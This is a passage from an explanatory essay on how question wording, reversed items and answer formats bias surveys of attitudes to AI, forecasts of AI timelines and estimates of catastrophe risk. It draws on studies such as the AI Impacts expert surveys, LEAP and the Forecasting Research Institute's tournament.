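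That pattern would arise if weaker students were more likely to agree with any statement. Agreeing would raise their scores on statements like "I work hard", hiding part of the gap between them and stronger students, and lower their scores on reversed statements, exaggerating the gap. A researcher who used only statements like "I work hard" would have concluded that these skills matter much less for achievement. The GovAI survey's comparison of lab staff with academics could have the same kind of error.

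### When reversal caused trouble

Reversed statements can also create a false pattern. Schmitt and Stults simulated 400 respondents answering 30 statements, with correlations taken from real questionnaires. They then made some respondents careless, simulating people who work out what the questionnaire is about from the first few statements and answer the rest in the same way, without noticing that some are reversed.

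When 5% of respondents were careless, the reversed statements began to cluster, but probably not enough for anyone to notice. At 10%, they typically formed their own factor, and at 15% every one of them belonged to it. An analyst could easily have mistaken this factor for a real attitude. Schmitt and Stults showed that this can happen but did not test whether real respondents behave this way.

They also describe a questionnaire on stress at work that may have this problem. Its eight statements about "role conflict" all describe stress, and its six about "role ambiguity" all describe the absence of stress. This means researchers can't separate the difference between the two concepts from the difference in wording.

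*Using reversed items in Likert scales* (Suárez-Alvarez, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2018) contains the most direct criticism of mixing directions. In the study, 374 people in Spain completed three versions of a 20-statement questionnaire on self-efficacy, which is people's confidence that they can handle things. One version had only favourable statements, another only reversed ones, and the third ten of each. Respondents took the versions in random order, at least a week apart.

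| | Favourable only | Reversed only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Fit of a single factor (CFI) | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Average score (out of 100) | 72.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |

Cronbach's alpha measures reliability and rises with the correlations between statements. The comparative fit index (CFI) is 1 when a model reproduces the correlations perfectly, and researchers commonly want at least 0.90. The mixed version looks worst on both measures, and Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues call mixing "a questionable practice".

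The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look, because acquiescence raises alpha when all the statements in a scale point the same way. In a 20-statement scale of this kind, with the correlations from the example above, alpha is 0.95, but only 76% of the variation in total scores comes from the attitude. Reversing half the statements improves the scale by raising that share to 94%, yet it lowers alpha to 0.93. A single-factor model will also fit a mixed scale badly whenever acquiescence is present, because the model doesn't account for it.

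Suárez-Alvarez and colleagues also expected that removing acquiescence would spread the scores out, and they count the mixed version's slightly narrower spread against it. But removing a source of variation should narrow the spread, and the differences in spread were not statistically significant.

Other results from the same experiment suggest that mixing the direction of the questions added errors of its own. If acquiescence were the only problem, the mixed version should have correlated much better with each one-directional version than those two did with each other, because acquiescence pushes their scores in opposite directions and cancels out in the mixed version. But the mixed version's correlations with them were 0.62 and 0.66, and the correlation between the two was 0.62. People with better verbal comprehension had somewhat more consistent scores, and the differences in average score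 disappeared after the team adjusted for verbal comprehension, which suggests that some respondents struggled with the wording.

Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing, should also make average confidence scores higher on favourable statements than on reversed ones, but people scored higher on the reversed ones. For example, 38% totally agreed that they were able to organise their own work, while 48.2% totally disagreed that they were "incapable" of it. "Incapable" is a harsh word, so rejecting it is easier than fully agreeing that one is "able". An analyst who treated the two statements as exact opposites would have calculated negative acquiescence.

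AI experts probably have better verbal comprehension than a general sample, so they should misread fewer statements. But many will answer in a second language, and busy experts can overlook the word "not" as easily as anyone else.

### Scales of attitudes to AI

Several questionnaires about AI already mix directions. All the results below come from the public, workers or students, and none from AI experts.

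The ATTARI-12, a scale built by Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) in *Attitudes towards AI*, has six statements favourable to AI and six unfavourable, partly to stop agreement bias from distorting the results. The statements, listed in TU Chemnitz's *ATTARI*, include "AI will make this world a better place" and "I have strong negative emotions about AI". These two aren't opposites, so they can't go into the percentage formula, but a total score across all 12 statements can still cancel agreement bias.

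Among 490 American respondents, a model with a single attitude factor fit the answers poorly (CFI 0.85). Adding a factor for the unfavourable statements raised the CFI to 0.98. This wording factor accounted for about 21% of the variation the statements shared, and the general attitude accounted for the rest. Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements doesn't always make a scale unreliable, though. This one had an alpha of 0.93, and when students took a German version twice, about a month apart, their scores had a correlation of 0.80.

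Juranek and Pochwatko (2026), in *Measurement of General Attitude Toward AI and its Relationship with AI Anxiety*, found nearly the same thing with a Polish translation. The CFI for a single factor was 0.84 and reached 0.99 only after they added factors for the wording and for whether statements concerned thoughts, feelings or behaviour. Careless answering may have contributed. On one recruitment platform, 42% of respondents failed an attention check, and the average respondent finished more than 50 items in under seven minutes. The check asked people to select "strongly agree", so anyone who chose that answer for every item would have passed.

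*Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* advises against calculating an overall score for the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS). In the study, 99 British respondents, nearly all in work, responded to 16 positive and 16 negative statements. Their answers formed two factors, one for each direction, which correlated at 0.59 after reverse-scoring. A single general attitude explained only 48% of the shared variation, well below the usual threshold of 85%. The ATTARI-12's 79% would also fall short on this kind of measure, yet Stein and colleagues treat their scale as measuring essentially one attitude.

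People may hold positive and negative attitudes toward AI at the same time. Of the 99 respondents, 86 agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 75 agreed that it threatens job security, so at least 62 agreed with both statements, which are compatible. Schepman and Rodway (2026), in *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, tested a ten-statement version on 1,406 people in total. They kept the two scores separate and discuss the public's ambivalence about AI as something a general scale should capture. Rózsa, Bandi and colleagues, in *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, also found two factors among 704 Hungarians.

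But a habit of agreeing could produce the same split. If the habit accounts for a share *s* of the variance that statements worded in the same direction have in common, the correlation between the two directions after reversal is (1 − s) − s, or 1 − 2s. The share has to be only about 21% to give a correlation of 0.59. Repeating the study in other samples wouldn't show which explanation is right, because people in those samples would have the same habit.

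A better test would add balanced statements on an unrelated subject, as the Billiet and McClendon model does. People who agree with both the positive and the negative statements about AI out of habit will do the same with statements about road safety, for example, but people who do so because they are ambivalent about AI have no reason to.

Krägeloh (2025) shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. The team gave 96 statements to 604 American adults, reverse-scored the 54 negative ones, and repeatedly removed statements that didn't fit a single scale. Only 14 remained, all of them positive. The team suspected that the wording had affected the result, so they started again and produced separate positive and negative scales of eight statements each.

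The answer options may have been partly responsible. They ran from "not agree at all" through "slightly agree" and "moderately agree" to "completely agree", so four of the five were forms of agreement. Reversing such a scale gives someone who slightly agrees that AI is harmful a score of 4 out of 5 in favour of AI, even though that answer expresses a mild worry.

### Using it with experts and officials

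Balanced keying suits surveys that ask experts to endorse policies, especially contested ones. The reversed version of each question should keep the same strength and details, and change only whether labs must take the action or need not.

Asking every expert both versions would be tedious, and some would notice the repetition and adjust their second answer to match the first. A split ballot, in which half the experts answer each version, avoids this but is less precise. With the percentages from the invented example and 51 respondents, as in the GovAI survey, the standard error of *a* would be about 5 points if everyone answered both statements and about 12 points with a split ballot. An error of 12 points is too large to distinguish strong acquiescence from none. With 327 respondents, the number in the survey of language researchers, the standard error with a split ballot would be about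 5 points.

Small surveys with many statements can do better by randomizing the direction of each statement for each respondent. In a survey of 50 recommendations, each expert would then see about 25 in each direction and none twice. The team could estimate the group's acquiescence by averaging the gaps between the two versions across all 50 recommendations, and could also estimate each person's tendency to agree. Even one such survey would replace guesses based on the general public with an estimate from experts.

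Respondents would need enough time to notice which way each statement is worded. Schmitt and Stults recommend warning them in the instructions that some statements are reversed, and advise against long runs of similar statements. They cite a 1967 experiment in which acquiescence was the largest factor in people's answers when they had to work fast, and the sixth largest when they were under less time pressure.

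Statements about readiness can use the same design. Half of a group of agencies could rate "we could shut down our AI systems within an hour", and the other half "we could not shut down our AI systems within an hour". This would correct for habitual agreement, but not for officials wanting their agency to look good. Those officials could agree with the first statement or disagree with the second, so the two halves would give consistent answers that were still too favourable.

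The method does not apply directly to questions that ask for a probability. A survey could still ask half its respondents for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and the other half for the chance that it doesn't. If the sum of the two averages differed from 100% by more than random error would explain, the gap would be a framing effect, which the formula for *a* would not correct.

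## How much do forecast dates change with the wording of the question?

Changing the wording of a question can move a forecast about AI by decades. In the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the forecast for a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task was 17 years away when the team gave respondents the probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when it gave them years and asked for the probabilities. The combined forecast for machines outperforming people in every occupation was 69 years later than the combined forecast for every task.

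The difference between 17 and 34 years is a framing effect, because both halves of the sample forecast the same event. The 69 years may partly reflect a real difference between two events.

### Naming the year or naming the probability

Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. In the fixed-probabilities questions, respondents gave the years for probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and in the fixed-years questions they gave the probabilities for set numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The well-known date of 2047 combines answers from both formats, so it lies between the dates the two formats give separately.

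Adamczewski gives the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | (not asked) |
| Chance within 50 years | (not asked) | 10% |

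For all tasks, the typical respondent asked to name a date put the 50% point 20 years away, while the typical respondent asked for the chance within 20 years said 30% and reached 50% only at 40 years. The dates at the 10% level also differ by a factor of two.

The same thing happened with single occupations. The median respondent asked about 2043 gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by then. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% chose 2043 or earlier.

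Opinion changed unusually fast between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT came out, and the combined forecast for all tasks moved 13 years closer. The effect of wording is larger, so anyone who compared a fixed-years date from one survey with a fixed-probabilities date from another could find a 17-year shift even if nobody had changed their mind. Opinion did change between the two surveys, though. Grace and colleagues point out that even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 answer of 37 years.

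AI Impacts has released results from the 2024 wave in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

The format has a less consistent effect on narrower tasks. Levermore (2023) compared the formats on ten tasks from the 2016 wave for which both had yielded answers about the same ten-year period. The fixed-years answers implied later dates for five tasks, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two. Ten tasks are too few to overturn the general pattern, but analysts clearly can't use the doubling for "every task" as a fixed conversion factor between the formats.

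Nobody seems to have established why the two formats produce different answers. The numbers in the question may act as hints. Asking for the years by which an event will be 10%, 50% and 90% likely suggests that it will become nearly certain at some point, and leaves respondents to decide only when. Asking how likely it is within 10, 20 and 40 years doesn't suggest this, and a sceptic can answer 0% three times. Researchers could test this explanation by giving half the respondents 5, 10 and 20 years instead. If that half gave a higher probability for 20 years than the other half did, the list itself would be affecting the forecast.

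When a question fixes the probability and asks for the number of years, sceptics can express their doubt only by entering an enormous number, and some did. The mean answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was about 784,000 years, so analysts use medians or average the fitted curves.

### Tasks and occupations

The team also assigned respondents at random to the tasks question or the occupations question, so differences between the two groups don't explain the 69-year gap. But the questions differed in more than the words "tasks" and "occupations".

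Only the tasks group read an instruction to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". The occupations group first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and dated that too, before giving a date for all occupations. The fixed-years questions also used slightly different years; the furthest was 40 years ahead for tasks and 50 for occupations.

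The instruction about disruption probably explains little. Suppose that respondents saw the two events as identical, and that the occupations group gave later dates only because they allowed for a disaster that would stop progress. Under fixed probabilities, the tasks group reached 90% at 50 years, while the occupations group had not yet reached 50%. The chance of a disaster would have to be *d*, where:

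90% × (1 − d) < 50%

This makes *d* more than 44% within 50 years. The fixed-years answers for 20 years, 30% and 2%, would be consistent only if a disaster were about 93% likely, which few AI researchers can believe.

The earlier questions are a more plausible cause. Someone who has just picked the hardest job they can think of, and decided it won't be automatable for another 80 years, can't consistently say that all jobs will be automatable in 20. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports that asking about specific jobs "massively changes" the forecasts. But only the people asked about specific jobs also forecast all occupations, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the earlier questions from that of the word "occupations". A survey could separate them by asking a third group about all occupations without any earlier questions.

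Respondents may also have understood the two events differently. "Every task" may bring to mind short, separate pieces of work, while a surgeon's occupation includes judgement, responsibility and dealing with surprises. This shouldn't matter under the survey's definitions, but the gap may show that many respondents did not picture all tasks when they read "every task".

Grace and colleagues also estimated the date by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then extrapolating that rate. The median result was 19 years, close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 years for all occupations. This supports the earlier date only weakly, because each estimate covers a single area and full automation depends on the slowest area, which will take longer than the typical one.

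Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, the one for tasks. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results. Seven gave at least one of the two dates; six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Because people will quote a single number anyway, Adamczewski recommends combining the answers to the two questions. His method gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

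An average of answers to two different questions may not answer either of them. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, but defends averaging on the grounds that the survey team already merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. That merger is easier to defend because both formats measure the same thing. Reporting both dates avoids the problem and takes only one more line.

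### A survey in which the formats agreed

The difference between formats does not appear in every survey of AI researchers. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would have subjective experience, that is, perceive or feel things from its own point of view. Researchers given fixed dates gave median probabilities of 1% for 2024, 25% for 2034 and 70% for 2100. Those given fixed probabilities answered 2030 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%.

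The team fitted curves to the answers and found no significant difference between the formats' median forecasts (p = 0.882). This result covers only the middle of the curves, so the ends may still differ. For 2100, the researchers' median answers were 70% in one format and 90% in the other.

Questions that fix a probability and ask for a year are also hardest to answer honestly at the far end. Respondents could not choose "never", which Dreksler and colleagues think may have made the forecasts earlier and less reliable. In another question, the median member of the public gave a 25% chance that AI will *never* have subjective experience. That answer limits the probability to 75% in any year, so at least half the public held a view that rules out a 90% chance. Yet among those who had to name a year for a 90% chance, the median answer was 2075.

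Some respondents must have given a date only because the form required one. The problem is smaller among AI researchers, whose median chance of "never" was 10%, but it still affects many of them. A survey that asks for dates at fixed probabilities should therefore first ask how likely the event is to happen at all.

### Which format is more reliable?

The most direct comparison of the two formats comes from a conference poster that is not about AI. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (2024), Zhu, Petrov and colleagues recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the dollar's value in Russian roubles on 31 May 2024. With fixed probabilities, respondents gave five exchange rates: one that they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of being at or below, one with a 25% chance, and so on up to 95%. With fixed values, they divided 100% among five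 ranges of exchange rate.

People's accuracy was more consistent with fixed probabilities than with fixed values. Their accuracy scores in the first and fifth surveys of a series correlated at 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed values. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well scores agree across questions, ranged from 0.54 to 0.76 across the sets of six questions with fixed probabilities, and from 0.06 to 0.56 with fixed values. Accuracy in the second, third and fourth surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and fifth with fixed probabilities, but 17% with fixed values.

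Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed-probability questions, especially for identifying good forecasters. That conclusion fits their evidence, but it doesn't mean that these questions produce more accurate dates. If a format made everyone's forecasts ten years too early, the best forecasters could still rank highest every time, and the correlations would be just as high.

Part of the advantage may also come from the scoring, because the team had to use a different accuracy score for each format. In their simulations, the score for fixed values had a narrow range whenever the outcome was close to what people expected, which makes it hard to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Some respondents also found fixed probabilities confusing. They entered values that fell as the probabilities rose, or that rose and then fell, although a value cannot logically fall as the probability of the outcome being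 "at or below" it rises. AI researchers would probably make this mistake less often than people recruited online.

### Which format has been closer to events?

The 2016 survey is now old enough for its dates to be tested more directly, against the milestones AI has since reached. Levermore scored its forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry, against what AI could do by February 2023, using only the fixed-probabilities answers because the earliest fixed-years forecasts were for 2026.

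Levermore counted 10 of the 32 milestones as reached by AI, and the experts' median forecasts implied about 9. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. Moving all the dates 1.5 times further away would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and bringing them closer by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29.

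The experts expected some tasks too early and others too late. Their median forecasts gave eight milestones at least a 50% chance by then, and AI had reached four of them. The other four included folding laundry as well as a person does and winning at *Angry Birds*. AI had also reached six milestones, including writing simple Python code, for which the experts' 50% date was 2026.

The ten-year fixed-years forecasts have now come due, but nobody appears to have scored the two formats against each other. A rough calculation shows which way the result is likely to go. For creating a song that reaches the top 40, the median respondent put the 50% point ten years away. Those who had to give the chance within ten years said 27.5%. If the same pair of answers applied to a whole group of tasks, and a share *x* of them happened in time, the Brier scores would be:

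fixed probabilities: 0.25

fixed years: 0.725²x + 0.275²(1 − x) = 0.076 + 0.45x

The two are equal when *x* is about 39%, halfway between the two forecasts. If AI reached more of the milestones than that, the fixed-probabilities answers were better.

In Levermore's table, 15 tasks had a 50% date of exactly ten years. AI had reached six of them, or 40%, by February 2023, with more than three years left, and that number can only have risen since. The gap between formats was smaller than this for some tasks, which would move the dividing line closer to 50%, or eight of the 15 tasks. Even so, the outcomes seem to favour the fixed-probabilities format.

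Other evidence also suggests that AI has progressed faster than expected. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in an earlier study, domain experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, underestimated AI's progress on the MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY benchmarks. When events come sooner than people predicted, the question format that produces earlier dates will score better, even if it isn't a better way to ask. If progress in some area had stalled, as it did for years with household robots, fixed-years questions would have seemed more accurate. Faster-than-expected progress is a reason to take the earlier dates seriously, but it doesn't show that researchers find it easier to express their beliefs as years.

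### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The range of answers on offer can also influence forecasters. In its first wave in 2025, LEAP described three scenarios for AI capabilities at the end of 2030 and labelled them slow, moderate and rapid progress. Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal.

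In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student and makes songs as good as a major label's. Household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, though slowly and with occasional help. Respondents had no option for less progress. Bouchard considered the scenario close to human-level AI and feared that it would anchor respondents, leading those who expected stagnation to treat fairly fast progress as the minimum.

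One of the LEAP report's authors replied that respondents only had to say which scenario would match reality *best*, so someone who expected stagnation could choose "slow", and that the panel was sophisticated enough to understand this. The author added that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, which lowers the quality of answers, and that other questions left room for very low expectations. Some people had told the team that AI had already achieved the slow scenario.

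The average expert's forecast gave the slow scenario only 28%. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, also argued that this figure should have been much higher if the panel had considered the scenario wildly ambitious.

Bouchard answered that nobody can rule out a framing effect by looking at the answers to one version of a question. A high figure for "slow" would have been taken as a sign that respondents had seen past the wording, and a low figure was now being taken as a sign that the wording was harmless. This is right, and it is why surveys use split ballots. If AI Impacts had asked only about tasks, the answers would not have shown that a question about occupations gives a date 69 years later.

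Bouchard's claim that the slow scenario was extremely aggressive is less convincing. By late 2026, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so at least that part of the scenario was a reasonable minimum. But a survey should let people express views that turn out to be wrong, and a fourth option for less progress would have been easy to add.

LEAP asked respondents what percentage of its panellists, looking back at the end of 2030, would choose each scenario, rather than how probable each scenario was. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid progress, but the institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

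A share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. As Bouchard noted, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose "rapid" anyway. Her best forecast of the share is:

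0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

If she expected a more divided panel, with 70% choosing "rapid" in one case and 20% in the other, she would forecast 30%, although her belief about AI would be the same. The share she forecasts equals her probability only if she expects the whole panel to agree on the right answer.

LEAP had a good reason to ask about votes. No neutral judge will be able to rule in 2030 on whether progress was "rapid", but anyone can count the panel's answers, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. This justifies including the question, but not presenting the answers as probabilities.

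In December 2025 the institute corrected the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match. The description is now accurate, but it is still unclear how respondents understood the question. One LEAP forecaster admitted misreading it, and took this as evidence that it was too confusing to be useful. Others may have given the probability of rapid progress, as the report's readers would have expected. Asking first for the probability of each scenario, and then for a forecast of the panel's vote, would have produced both a direct answer and one the institute could score.

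The LEAP author also said in November 2025 that the panel's surveys would include tests of framing, and promised to share the results. Such tests would be especially valuable because LEAP questions the same people repeatedly. AI Impacts gives each respondent only one format to reduce confusion. This allows a clean comparison between groups, but it can't show whether the same researcher would give contradictory answers to the two formats some months apart.

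### Do politicians and other elites resist framing?

Experiments on politicians suggest that power and experience don't make people immune to wording effects, so surveys of officials and executives still need careful wording. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with ordinary citizens.

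In some of the tasks, the politicians chose between a safe option and a risky one. In the classic version, a disease threatens 600 people, and the safe programme can be described as certain to "save 200" or as one under which "400 will die". People tend to choose the safe programme when the options are described in terms of lives saved, and the risky one when they are described in terms of deaths. This kind of wording strongly affected the politicians' choices. They were also more inclined than other people to continue a failing course of action after investing in it, and to keep a policy because it was described as the status quo.

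Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, brought together many experiments run on both elites and the public. Elites generally responded to the treatments much as the public did, and Kertzer concludes that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. Where their attitudes differ, it is often because elites have a different mix of ages, genders and education levels, rather than because of their expertise.

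These experiments mostly concern political choices, and an official may be harder to sway on a subject she works on every day. However, wording affected AI researchers' forecasts even in their own field. In a passage that Levermore quotes, the 2016 survey team reports that the researchers gave later forecasts under fixed-years questions, as did people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to test the questions.

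## How much does the stated risk of catastrophe depend on how it is asked?

The wording of the question hardly changed AI researchers' stated chance of catastrophe, though it moved their forecast dates by decades. Four wordings in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI all produced medians of 5% or 10%. A bigger change to the question had a much larger effect on members of the public. College graduates first gave AI a median 2% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, but their median fell to 1 in 30 million after they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X".

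### Four wordings, similar answers

Everyone in the 2023 survey answered the first of the four questions. Respondents had to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then judge how "positive or negative" the overall impact on humanity would be "in the long run". They answered by dividing 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

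Near the end of the survey, each respondent also got one of three questions, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause or the time limit.

| Question | Cause | Time limit | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five outcomes | machines that can do every task | none | 5% | 38% |
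| General | "future AI advances" | none | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 10% | 51% |
| Hundred years | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 5% | 41% |

In one passage, Grace and colleagues describe the last three figures as the shares of people who answered "greater than 10%". They must have meant "at least 10%", because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median for that question would be above 10%.

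The median rose from 5% to 10%, but the share of people giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. People answer in round numbers, so the median can double when a few more of them choose 10%. With groups of about 1,300 and 660 people, the 4-point difference could be due to chance.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so answers to the loss-of-control question should be no higher than answers to the general one. If anything, they were slightly higher, perhaps because naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a time limit lowered the answers, which is consistent, since a catastrophe within 100 years can't be more likely than a catastrophe at any time.

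AI Impacts uses this logic to combine the three groups. Anyone who sees at least a 5% chance within 100 years must see at least a 5% chance overall, so the median for the whole sample should be at least 5%. This is reasonable if respondents' answers are consistent with the logic, and the loss-of-control result is a small reason to doubt that they are.

The four results are also less independent than they look. Every respondent estimated the probability of "extremely bad" outcomes before reaching the extinction question, and someone who has just written 5% is likely to write something similar again. A cleaner test would give some respondents only the extinction question.

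### What the 5% refers to

Because the question covers both extinction and disempowerment, the answers don't show how likely researchers think literal extinction is. A respondent who sees a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment may give the same 5% answer as one who sees almost no chance of extinction and a 5% chance that people survive with no say over their future. AI Impacts chose the broad wording to cover every scenario that effectively ends humanity, but suspects that extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments.

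"Disempowerment" is vague too. If people gradually hand most decisions to AI and live comfortably, some researchers would call that permanent and severe disempowerment, while others would call it a success. "Extremely bad" is broader still, since it could include a permanent dictatorship.

Grace and colleagues note that answers about "extremely bad" outcomes were close to those about extinction or disempowerment. They suggest that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. Similar medians are weak evidence for this, because people round their answers and may repeat an earlier one.

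News reports often dropped the distinction. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines were variations on the claim that researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Asking for the two probabilities separately would have prevented this and added one question to the survey.

### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The largest known effect of question format comes from a side experiment to a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The median domain expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

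For comparison, the institute put similar questions to 912 college graduates recruited online. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between those of the superforecasters and the experts. The institute then surveyed the same pool of people again and gave them ten examples of events with known probabilities. These included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents gave their answers in the form "1 in X".

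| Event by 2100 | Percentage | "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratio of the two risks changed much less between formats than the estimates did. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes in the first format and half in the second.

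The institute changed the examples and the answer format together, so the experiment can't show which change mattered, and either could have. A box for a percentage invites whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. In the "1 in X" format, X can be as large as the respondent likes. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk as smaller when it appears as "5%" than when it appears as "1 in 20". Someone who wants to convey that a risk is slight might therefore give a lower probability in the "1 in X" format. But that finding concerns how people read risks, and it doesn't suggest a 600,000-fold effect.

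The examples could plausibly have more effect, because someone who has never thought about very small probabilities learns that the chance of death by lightning is 1 in 300,000 and can judge whether extinction is more or less likely. Being asked again may also have affected the answers, since respondents can take a list of rare events as a hint that their first answer was too high. A split ballot with four groups would separate these explanations. Each person would answer only once, either as a percentage or as "1 in X", and either with or without examples.

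In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, described a follow-up to this result in which the team removed the rarest examples from the list. Several respondents then chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger said they may have had no sense of scale, or may have been trying to express that the risk is very low. In either case their answers depended on the list, so neither 1 in 30 million nor 2% is a direct measure of people's beliefs.

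Officials can have the same trouble with numbers. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, was asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction. She said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%, a figure many forecasters would find alarming.

### Is the smaller number more accurate?

The examples did not necessarily correct a mistake, and 1 in 30 million may not be the considered answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a tiny probability usually rests on an argument that the event can hardly happen, and that argument may be wrong. If the chance of a flaw in that argument is much larger than the probability itself, the estimate is suspect.

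Suppose that someone has an argument that puts extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million. She thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. Her overall probability should be:

(999/1,000 × 1/30,000,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/100) ≈ 1 in 100,000

That is 300 times her original figure, although she was 99.9% sure of her argument. This is less of a problem for the risk of death by lightning, because people count those deaths every year.

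A forecaster can greatly exaggerate rare risks and still have an excellent record, so past accuracy can't show which estimates are right either. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never answers below 1%. With the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better. Their figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, about 80,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than any tournament could include.

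Researchers can test the formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from bee stings, an example Karger suggests. He told Rodriguez and Harris that Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment of this kind, and that some formats seemed to produce more accurate answers than others in early results from a few hundred people. This could identify a better way to ask about small probabilities in general. It would be less informative about AI, because a format that helps people recall how rarely bees kill anyone may not help them judge something that has never happened.

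### Would experts' answers fall too?

As of September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with superforecasters or domain experts, though Karger said it might, so the size of the effect on AI researchers was unknown. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents might show a similar effect, but expect knowledge of AI and training in mathematics to reduce it. That is likely, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If AI researchers' estimates fell by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the public's 600,000, their 5% would become 1 in 12,000.

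AI Impacts gives several reasons for thinking that respondents who write 5% don't mean a tiny probability. One is that a researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001%, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would likely enter 0% or 1% rather than 5%.

The college graduates' answers suggest a problem beyond rounding. Half of them gave at least 5% for extinction from any cause, and half later gave 1 in 15 million or less. Unless these were almost entirely different people, some must have given both answers. For them, "5%" may have been just a familiar way to say that something is unlikely.

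AI Impacts also points out that many respondents gave 10%, 50% or other high numbers. If 5% really meant almost nothing, many researchers would hold views above 10% and almost none would hold a view near 5%, which would be strange. This is a better argument, but it doesn't show how many of the 5% answers come from moderately worried people, and Khan's 15% suggests that even a two-digit answer can be meant as reassurance.

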